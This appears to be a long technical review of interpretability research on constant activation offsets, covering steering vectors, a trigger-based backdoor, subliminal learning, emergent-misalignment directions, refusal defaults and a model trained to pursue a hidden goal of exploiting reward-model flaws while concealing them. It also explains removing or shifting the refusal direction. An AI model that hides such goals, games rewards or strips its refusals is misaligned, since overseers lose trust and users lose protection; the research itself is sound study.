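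The fixed vector for safe choices had a recognizable meaning. The vocabulary entries closest to it included "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", along with the unrelated "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo was not close to any relevant words.

Wang, Engels and colleagues also froze the whole model and trained a single vector from scratch. On the first three tasks, these vectors matched or beat the adapters. The researchers suggest that the model already represents concepts such as caution and uses them in many contexts, so one vector that activates the concept changes all the behavior that depends on it.

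However, the researchers added these trained vectors only at certain tokens, so the vectors were not constant offsets for every input. On the risk task, they added the vector at the last token before the answer, and on the location and function tasks, they added it at the tokens of the code name. On the location task, the vector has no effect on a prompt that never mentions City 12345, so it works more like a definition of a new word than like a default.

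The vectors are also not unique. Five training runs on the same function, with different random seeds, gave vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. These vectors were also unlike the obvious candidate, the model's activation for the real function's name minus its activation for the code name. So a vector that produces a behavior is not necessarily the one that ordinary fine-tuning would add.

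*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for models that describe their own learned behavior. A rank-1 adapter in one layer did about as well as rank-32 adapters throughout the model. A small gap remained on the most complex behavior, a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a certain word.

### How a constant can depend on a trigger

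Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a fixed vector to perform the backdoor task, which is surprising because the model must behave differently when the trigger is present. When they added the vector at the last token of every prompt, the model chose correctly on nearly all new examples, with and without the trigger.

Attention can explain this. If we ignore normalization and the layers in between, adding a vector s to the last token's state adds a fixed vector to that token's query in a later head. Like GPT-2's query bias, this raises the attention scores of tokens with certain keys. If the trigger has such a key and its value vector promotes risky choices, the head pushes the model toward risk only when the trigger is in the context.

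For example, take a head that can attend to a sink with a score of 4 and three other tokens with scores of 0. If one of the three is the trigger and s adds 7 to its score, the trigger receives this much attention:

| | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Without the vector | – | 2% |
| With the vector | – | 95% |

To test this explanation, Wang, Engels and colleagues restored the last token's original queries while leaving the vector in place. When they did this in all layers, the trigger stopped working. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

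The vector did not produce out-of-context reasoning on this task. Models with the vector and models with adapters both did worse than the original Gemma when asked whether they had a trigger. The experiment shows that a fixed vector can implement a conditional behavior if the model can already distinguish the condition, but it doesn't show that a fixed vector can give the model knowledge of that behavior.

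### Training only one vector per layer for reasoning

Mathematical reasoning is a harder test because each problem needs different steps. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze four models and trained one vector per layer, which they added to the residual stream at every token. They trained the vectors with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever it put the correct final answer in a box. The method resembles BitFit, but BitFit's biases act on a layer's output before it joins the residual stream, as *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) points out.

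The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the training and test problems came from the same collection. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH is harder. The LoRA adapters had rank 4.

| Test and model | Before training | All weights trained | Vectors only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
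| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |

In all eight cases, the vectors achieved about 80 percent or more of the improvement from training all the weights. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested each model on the collection it had not trained on, which makes 16 comparisons in total. The vectors fell short of full training in ten of them. LoRA closed the gap in two of those ten, narrowed it in seven and widened it in one. These results are weaker than the paper's statement that LoRA always closes the gap, but they suggest that part of the improvement requires changes that depend on the input.

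The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities that the models already have. The largest gains, from under 1 percent to over 70 percent, are weak evidence for this because some of the improvement probably comes from learning the answer format. A model that solves a problem but doesn't put the answer in a box gets no credit. The gains of the Instruct model, which started at 66 and 33 percent, are more informative.

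Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues followed up on their earlier work in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), training a vector in one layer of a model at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the last layer achieved more than half of the improvement from full training. Its main effect was to make the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the unmodified model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely, but its effect was smaller.

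The vector is present at every position but mostly affects the first word. This can happen because of the softmax. Adding 3 to a word's logit raises a probability of 10 percent to 69 percent, but raises a probability of 0.001 percent to only 0.02 percent. "To" is a plausible first word for a solution but rarely a plausible next word in the middle of an equation.

Several single-layer vectors matched the full set when the models always chose the most probable token, but none did when the models sampled their answers from the predicted probabilities.

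Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues also measured the effect of a fixed vector on later layers, where the shift it causes is only partly the same at every token. One layer after they added the vector, the shifts at different tokens still pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities to the mean shift of at least 0.8. The similarity then fell, though it stayed above 0.3, and rose again near the end of the model.

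The vectors sometimes worked in related models too. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the chat version 94 percent of the improvement it got from its own vectors. But vectors from the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B made the chat version worse.

### Reading the training topic from an average

The evidence so far shows that a constant can often replace fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for constants that ordinary fine-tuning had left. They averaged d(x) in the middle layer over 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data, separately for each of the first five tokens.

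They interpreted these averages in two main ways. First, they inserted a scaled copy of the average into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and recorded the words it predicted. Second, they added the average to the fine-tuned model at every token, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning did. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, one model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

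The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six played a game that involved hiding a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers. The average share of the top 20 words that were relevant to the training topic ranged from 20 to 80 percent, depending on the type of training and the model.

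Minder and colleagues then gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. A second model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad topic. Some agents could also send prompts to the original and fine-tuned models.

| Information available to the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
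|---|---|---|
| Average differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Average differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No average differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The traces persisted in a much harder comparison. Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of the base model, which had no chat training, from those of the chat model after narrow fine-tuning, so the difference also included everything chat training had changed. For five false facts in two models, the traces were somewhat weaker, but the agent's grades did not drop significantly.

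A readable average of d(x) shows that fine-tuning shifted the model toward its training topic even on texts about something else. It does not prove that d(x) is constant, because a varying quantity also has an average. The shift was usually easiest to read at the first few tokens and weaker at later ones, so it varied by position.

Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant push toward baking reduces the loss on all of them. To test this, they took the direction of the average activation difference between the two models and set the fine-tuned model's component along it to the original model's value. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. It improved predictions of ordinary web text in Qwen and Llama, as expected if the constant is useful only for the training topic. In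 Gemma, it made those predictions slightly worse, but so did similar replacements along unrelated directions.

If the overfitting explanation is right, more varied training data should also weaken the constant. The researchers mixed ordinary web text into a set of 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding one tenth as much web text substantially reduced the traces, and with equal amounts, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2. However, the added text sometimes made models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

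Chat training left few or no traces. Models usually learn refusal during broad training on many kinds of request, so the strong constant offsets in narrowly fine-tuned models don't show that chat training produces refusal in the same way.

### How lists of numbers can transmit a preference

The cat-loving model is an example of subliminal learning. A teacher model with the instruction "You love cats" writes lists of numbers, and researchers remove anything that refers to cats. A student starts as the same model without the instruction. After training on the lists, it also prefers cats.

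*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains subliminal learning by comparing two vectors. The teacher vector is the average shift that the teacher's instruction causes in the model's activations. The student vector is the average shift that fine-tuning causes when no instruction is given. The two vectors became closely aligned during training.

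Adding the student vector to the original model increased the preference. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the student's preference. When the teacher vector was removed while the teacher wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference passed to new students.

The numbers can carry the preference because a vector for "cats" also affects text unrelated to cats. A student can imitate those side effects by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference. This also explains why some preferences don't transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the teacher vector directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced no preference, and students didn't learn one for those four either.

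However, subliminal learning appeared only with low-rank training (LoRA). Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, did not produce it in any of the three language models tested. Full fine-tuning on the outputs of a teacher with an added vector could still install that vector, but the effect was weaker and less consistent. The earlier LoRA results may therefore overstate how much fine-tuning works by adding a fixed vector.

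### Single directions behind emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. If fine-tuning makes insecure code more likely by adding a constant vector for malicious personas, the model would add the same vector on other subjects, which would help explain why the behavior spreads.

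In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found evidence for such a vector in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features whose average activation rose after fine-tuning on bad code or advice. One feature, the "toxic persona", is normally most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction at every token made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation also separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

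But this direction doesn't account for all of the misalignment. Ten features strongly controlled it, with different effects. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase errors. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice also behaved differently from each other, and none of them matched the pattern of behavior that any single feature produced.

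Fine-tuning on bad advice can also weaken an existing constant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes the feature whose activation fell the most. In chats, this feature is normally most active on the marker that opens every assistant reply, so it may be a default shared by all chat-formatted inputs. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1 percent in every misaligned model. Many of the other features that restored good behavior had little effect when the researchers subtracted them from the original model, so losing one such feature may not be enough to cause misalignment.

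Average differences between models give a more direct test. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, averaged d(x) over the requests in a narrow training set and added a multiple of the result to the original model. In several model families, this produced harmful answers on a wide range of unrelated topics. The direction is evidently enough to cause broad misalignment. But they enlarged the vector, so the result doesn't show that the shift at its natural size explains all of the fine-tuned model's behavior.

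Removing misalignment tends to be harder than producing it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found this in artificial settings, where one direction easily induced the bad behavior but only partly reversed it after fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced the direction to attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Three of the five most important heads were the same in all three versions. Replacing the output of a version's top five heads with what the original model would have computed gave these rates of misaligned answers:

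| Fine-tuning data | Before replacement | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% |

The rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers each. They suggest that a few heads account for much of the effect, but not all of it.

Two studies examine whether the same activation directions work after fine-tuning or in other models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Adding an honesty vector from the original model lowered the rate. We would expect this if fine-tuning shifted the model's activations without changing what its directions mean. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent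 Misalignment* (2026) found effective directions within each of four small models, but transferring a direction to another model changed that model's behavior without specifically controlling misalignment.

Other results don't fit a pure constant. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found moderate to high overlap between the shifts on training prompts and those on unrelated evaluation prompts, whereas a constant d(x) would make them identical. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily on prompts structured like the training prompts. A constant could still produce uneven behavior, because some prompts leave the model closer to a bad answer than others, but it could not by itself produce uneven shifts at the layer where it is added.

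*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models' apparent recovery after only a few good examples depended largely on the length of the training responses. It also reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. Until researchers control for details such as response length, a direction that separates two models could partly reflect differences in style.

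### When must a behavior depend on the input?

The toy refusal score shows the limits of a constant that directly affects a decision. Changing the constant moves all four scores by the same amount, so their order from highest to lowest is always harm only, neutral, both signals, known answer only. Raising the constant enough makes the model refuse everything, and lowering it enough makes it answer everything. But no constant can make it refuse requests with both signals and answer neutral ones, because neutral requests score higher. Of the 16 ways to assign "refuse" or "answer" to the four kinds of request, changing the constant can produce only five.

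A constant added at an earlier layer can do more, because later layers respond to it in combination with the text. The backdoor vector is an example. But the model must already compute something that differs between inputs that should produce the behavior and inputs that shouldn't. A fixed vector can direct attention to a trigger that has a distinctive key, but it can't give two tokens different keys if the model represents them identically.

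Many methods that change activations are not limited to adding a constant. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average, while training only 0.04 percent as many parameters. Their shifts could depend on the model's current state, so this is evidence that small changes can replace fine-tuning, but not that constant ones can. They also proved, for a simplified layer, that changing weights and changing activations can produce different functions.

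To measure how much of a behavior is constant, researchers could replace d(x) with its average, kept at its natural size, at every token and compare the result with the fine-tuned model. If nothing changes, the variation in d(x) didn't matter. Wang, Engels and colleagues came close to this test when they replaced an adapter with its average contribution. They found a partial loss, which suggests that the variation mattered somewhat. The test should also include prompts on which the fine-tuned model is supposed to behave normally, because the effects of an overly general vector would appear there first.

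A constant can also remain in the weights after its effect on behavior has faded. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering vectors into models' weights and then fine-tuned the models further. The behavior often moved back toward its original state, but across 20 runs, fine-tuning reversed only 0.4 percent of the edit on average, and never more than 2 percent. Fine-tuning mostly changed the weights in other ways that counteracted the vector.

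## Is "I can't answer that" the model's default state?

If a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, which sport Michael Batkin (an invented name) plays, it apologizes and says it can't find a definitive record of an athlete by that name. Without chat markers, the same model completes the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, propose that the model declines by default in a chat and answers only when something in the question switches this default off.

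### How a familiar name switches the default off

In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for the Batkin question, features for sports promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes an apology more strongly.

The "can't answer" features receive input from two sets of features. One set is active in Human/Assistant conversations on any topic. The other is a set of "unknown name" features, which a general feature for first names helps to activate. The model therefore seems to treat a question as unanswerable, and a name as unfamiliar, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

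When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". The toy refusal score has the same structure. A constant of 1.5 favors refusal, and a "known answer" signal subtracts 3.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features while the model ran.

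| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" and "known entity" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | Activate "unknown name" features | Does not refuse |

The first two results fit the account, but the third was unexpected. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activations, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

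The same account explains some hallucinations. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, Haiku replies that it can't confidently name one. When asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it names a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name weakly activates some of the "known answer" features even though the model doesn't know the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

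In the toy refusal score, suppose a familiar name raises "known answer" to 0.6 even though the model doesn't know the answer. The score is then 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, and the model makes something up. At 0.4, the score would be 0.3 and the model would decline. The constant is the same in both cases, so the error comes from the "known answer" signal, which responds to the familiarity of the name instead of to knowledge of the answer.

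### Entity features in Gemma 2

A few months earlier, *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had reported features for known and unknown entities in Google's Gemma 2. They tested the model on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active almost only on one group. The best "known entity" feature is active on "Michael Jordan", and the best "unknown entity" feature on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

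These autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also affected the chat model. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown entity" direction to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, many more than before. Preventing the model from writing along this direction greatly reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused a signal the base model already had.

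Some later attention heads retrieve facts from the last token of a name, and they attend to that token less when the "unknown entity" direction is stronger. Steering with this direction may therefore make the model refuse partly by making the answer harder to retrieve.

These findings support the idea that familiarity influences refusal, but they don't establish that refusal is Gemma's default. Gemma has a feature that activates on unfamiliar names, which could produce the refusal without any constant. The search also excluded every feature that was active on more than 2 percent of random tokens, so it could not have found one that is always active.

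### Steering compared with ordinary activations

Ferrando and colleagues steered with vectors about twice as long as the residual stream's state. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether the same features matter at the values they normally take. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and questions about unknown entities, with 400 in each experiment.

| Change to the "unknown entity" feature | Effect on the share of questions the model declined |
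|---|---|
| Published steering method | Rose from 33 to 79 percent |
| Raised at the name only, to the value that steering reaches | Rose by 12 points |
| Raised at the name only, to a high but natural value | Rose by 1.5 points |

The last change is too small to distinguish from zero. In another test, Che and Li matched 148 questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. The model declined the questions about unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the "unknown entity" feature's value from the unknown question to the known one reproduced only 12 percent of this gap, and copying it in the other direction removed only 7 percent. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

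They also tried a broader direction, the average difference between the model's states on known and unknown entities. In Gemma, copying values along this direction reproduced 27 percent of the gap and removed 61 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reproduced 89 percent and removed only 7 percent. Other parts of Llama may carry the same information, which could explain why changing one location can trigger a refusal but does little to prevent one.

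The feature that steers refusal strongly therefore seems to carry little of the natural difference between known and unknown entities. The Haiku experiments have a similar weakness, since they also needed unusually large changes. They show that the "known answer" features can switch the default off, but not how much these features contribute to switching it off on an ordinary question.

### Recognizing an unknown name without declining

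A model can register that a name is unfamiliar and still make up an answer. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested this in four model families with questions about real and invented Polish people and places. A simple classifier read each model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In the largest model of each family, the classifier gave a real entity a higher score than an invented one in 86 to 93 percent of pairs.

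Yet only one of those four models, Gemma-4-12B, ever declined to answer, and it did so about half of the time or more. Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B each gave 1,600 answers with no refusals, including 400 about invented entities. Brzezinka concludes that familiarity is separate from the policy that turns it into a refusal.

Gemma-4-12B's policy doesn't depend only on familiarity either. It refused 52 to 64 percent of the time when asked about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3 percent when asked about real cities. Its default is evidently more cautious for people than for places.

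Brzezinka also steered Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction on questions about athletes. Steering toward "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24 to 100 percent. Steering toward "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73 percent to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for them. Random vectors of the same length never produced a refusal and usually ruined the text. However, the steering acted at every token of the answer, so it does not show how much the model's own familiarity signal contributes to its decision before it starts writing.

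Gemma 2 2B shows the same gap between recognition and refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found that, from the fifth layer on, a classifier could perfectly separate the model's internal states on questions about real entities from those on questions about invented ones. Without steering, the model still made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented entities. Steering it by adding the average difference between the two groups of states made it refuse less often, not more.

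Galeone and colleagues emphasize that a direction for detecting invented entities is almost perpendicular to one for refusal, at about 83 degrees. The angle was nearly identical before and after chat training, so they infer that it dates from pretraining. These angles are weak evidence because both directions were built from a few handpicked words, such as "Unfortunately" and "cannot", using the model's final matrix. The angle may have stayed the same only because chat training hardly altered the matrix rows for those words. Galeone and colleagues also report that such angles don't predict which behaviors researchers can steer. The model's frequent fabrication despite perfect detection of invented entities is stronger evidence for a separate refusal policy.

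Models could also respond to an unfamiliar name with something vague but true. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports that classifiers can reliably tell known from unknown entities, but that models strongly prefer specific completions for both.

### Models that answer by default

The default can also be to answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147. All the refusals were on questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, nearly all of which named a year. The model failed about two thirds of a set of obscure questions about earlier events but refused none of them, so not knowing the answer was not enough to make it refuse.

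Kazei then searched a sparse autoencoder for features that distinguished refusals from wrong answers. Several features marked refusals, including one for the opening word "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff". No comparable feature marked wrong answers in general. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default and needs a signal to refuse.

The pattern of refusals is stronger evidence for this conclusion than the missing feature. A sparse autoencoder tends to learn a feature for the rarer of two states and represent the common one in its fixed vector. Kazei's autoencoder was trained on the base model with general text, where refusals are rare, so it could have learned features for refusal regardless of which state was the chat model's default.

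Steering affected the opening words more reliably than the answer. With a strong push toward refusal, 97 percent of the questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly got a reply that opened like a refusal, but only 30 percent got an actual refusal, because the model often went on to answer anyway. Forcing it to start with the same words, without changing its internal state, had about the same effect. Steering away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers, while nearly all correct answers stayed correct.

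Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5 percent of the post-cutoff questions that it didn't answer correctly. Kazei therefore groups it with Claude 3.5 Haiku as a model that declines by default, and suggests that post-training determines the default. This is plausible, but the refusal rate alone can't show that Llama declines by default, because the rate would be the same if a recent year in the question strongly triggered refusal.

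A model's default can also depend on how the user asks. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity. The model favored "Yes" even for unknown entities, although the chat version often declines to answer factual questions about them. A constant that favors refusing to give a fact need not favor admitting to not knowing the entity.

### A hidden goal that was active in every chat

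Another experiment in the Haiku study gives clearer evidence that an internal state can depend on the chat format alone. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. Its training data described a fictional study of flaws in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. In the fictional study, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, for example, and to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these supposed flaws and not to disclose them. It then also exploited flaws that it had encountered only in the descriptions.

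Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the fictional flaws. In ordinary text, it was active almost only where the text mentioned those flaws. They gave the model 100 short questions and statements, with and without Human/Assistant formatting. The feature was active on all 100 with the formatting and on only one without it, a request for a poem about Paris. Five related features were active on 19 to 100 percent of the formatted prompts and on 0 to 3 percent of the unformatted ones.

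The training text for the feature dictionary helped here, because it included the fictional study but no chats. An autoencoder trained only on this model's chats would probably have absorbed such a feature into its fixed vector.

The features were always active in chats, but their effect on the output depended on the topic. When the user asked for a one-line poem, these features combined with poetry features to make an extra verse more likely. Suppressing the always-active features lowered the probability of that verse from about 48 percent to 12 percent. After a question about law schools, the model reminded the user to call the emergency number in 42 percent of its continuations and to vote in 56 percent. With the features suppressed, these rates fell to 6 percent and 0 percent.

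The constant was only part of the cause of the odd behavior. When a user asked for the best ingredient for soup, the model answered "Chocolate" mainly because general recipe features promoted that word directly, a habit the model had learned because training rewarded chocolate in recipes. Suppressing the hidden-goal features still changed its answer to "vegetables", so the constant mattered even where its own contribution was small.

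### The chat template as the source of the constant

The hidden-goal feature was active on 100 prompts with chat formatting and inactive on 99 of the same prompts without it. A bias parameter is present in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. At most, it could bring the feature closer to its threshold. The feature's activity is constant only across chat-formatted inputs, and it comes from the template.

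The "can't answer" default appears to be constant in the same sense. In the graph, part of its input comes from features that respond to Human/Assistant conversations. Messages to a deployed chatbot normally arrive in the Human/Assistant template, so the template's contribution looks just like a learned bias until someone removes or changes the markers.

The markers have this effect only because training changed how the model responds to them. A base model that has never processed the markers has not learned to associate them with apologizing.

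The Batkin example is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of the markers. The version without them was an unfinished statement, while the chat version was a question that asked for a one-word answer. The test with 100 prompts isolates that effect better because the words stayed the same. But it measured the activity of a feature in a deliberately misaligned model, not how often an ordinary model declines to answer.

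Removing the markers also removes the cue that an assistant is speaking, so the style and purpose of the text can change along with how often the model guesses. If the refusals disappear, they depended on the format in some way, but the result doesn't show which marker mattered or which later layers used it.

### The default persona as a position

The template doesn't fix everything about the assistant's character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how far the internal states of chat models move when the models play other characters. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to act as 275 characters, including a consultant, a pirate and a ghost, and averaged the residual stream over the responses for each character. The axis is a difference between averages:

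Assistant axis = average state as the default assistant − average state across the other characters.

They also computed the direction along which the characters differed most. The default assistant was only 3 percent of the full range from one end of it. On each of the next nine directions, it was nearer the middle, at least 27 percent of the range from either end. Characters such as "consultant" and "reviewer" were at the assistant's end of the main direction, and "ghost" and "bard" were at the other.

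The axis partly exists before chat training. When Lu and colleagues added it to base models, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. Chat training seems to have moved the default character toward one end of a range that already existed.

The axis locates the default persona relative to other characters within the chat format. This method can't measure what the template contributes, because the default and role-played responses both came from chats, and subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever the template adds to both.

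That position also changes during a conversation, although the markers stay the same. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant's end when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis. The default persona is therefore a usual position that shifts with the conversation rather than a constant offset.

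To keep the models near that position, Lu and colleagues used a correction called activation capping. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a chosen minimum, they replace the state h with

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

For example, with a minimum of 10, a state at 7 on the axis moves up by 3, while a state at 12 stays where it is. An ordinary steering vector would push both by the same amount. Capping at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent on prompts that assign the model a dangerous persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

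## Does refusal of harmful requests depend on a constant?

The "can't answer" default in Claude 3.5 Haiku is weak evidence about how models refuse harmful requests. A request for malware contains something the model can detect, so refusing it doesn't require a default, even though the refusal can begin with the same words as an apology for not knowing an athlete. Researchers have mostly studied refusals of harmful requests using other models and methods.

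The best-known result is that one direction controls refusal of harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a direction in the residual stream that the model needs in order to refuse harmful requests. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues don't claim to know what the direction represents.

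They found the direction by averaging a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, at the chat markers that follow the user's message, and subtracting one average from the other. The subtraction cancels any constant shared by both averages, so the direction's existence doesn't show whether a constant contributes to refusal.

### Zero is not the neutral point

Measuring an activation's position along the refusal direction requires a reference point. The simplest choice is the zero vector, which assumes that an activation with no component along the direction involves no refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that this assumption is unjustified, because typical activations are often far from zero and the usual level of a behavior need not be "none".

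They measure from a reference point v₀ instead. If v is the activation and r is the refusal direction, the position along r is

α = r · (v − v₀) / |r|² = (r · v) / |r|² − (r · v₀) / |r|².

The last term is the same for every activation. It makes α an affine function of v (a linear function plus a constant, like Wx + b).

The next step is to choose v₀ and the length of r. Let m₀ be the average activation on harmless requests and m₁ the average on harmful ones. Marshall and colleagues want a scale on which 0 is the harmless average and 1 is the harmful average. Moving from 0 to 1 must then add exactly m₁ − m₀, so r = m₁ − m₀, and the reference point is m₀. To put an activation at a chosen position α, they replace v with

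v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(m₀) + αr,

where proj means the component along r. Earlier methods used only some of these terms. An ordinary steering vector adds αr to whatever is already there, and removing the direction outright subtracts proj(v) without adding proj(m₀).

The missing term can have a large effect. Suppose again that activations along the refusal direction average 5 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones. On the new scale, an original value of zero becomes (0 − 1)/4 = −0.25, slightly below the harmless average. In another model with averages of 45 and 41, it becomes (0 − 41)/4 = −10.25, far outside the range later layers normally receive.

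Something like this seems to have happened in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which carries a running state from token to token instead of attending to earlier tokens. The model produced strings of digits and word fragments when Marshall and colleagues removed the refusal direction outright, but it wrote coherent text when they restored the constant proj(m₀). The two interventions differ only by that fixed vector, so its absence must have caused the nonsense. They also inspected the activations and found that removing the direction was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

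The recurrent model stops producing grammatical text without the constant along the refusal direction. Removing that constant creates the same problem as zeroing an activation that always lies between 100 and 102.

Marshall and colleagues tested the full formula on ten open models, including Llama 3 70B, which also judged whether each reply was a refusal. In their view, a good method of control should have the same effect on every prompt. An ordinary steering vector doesn't do this, because a harmful request starts further along the scale than a harmless one, and adding the same amount to both leaves the gap between them unchanged. In Llama 3 8B, the full formula brought the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests much closer together.

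The control was still imperfect, and some of the ten models resisted every method. A more sophisticated technique for erasing information didn't help in preliminary tests and often made the results worse. So position along one line doesn't fully determine refusal, even when measured from the right reference point.

### An offset in the scale is not a cause

These results show that the scale on which we measure refusal has an offset. They don't show that a constant makes models refuse. An offset can reflect where a scale puts its zero, which is why water freezes at 273 on the Kelvin scale and at 0 on the Celsius scale.

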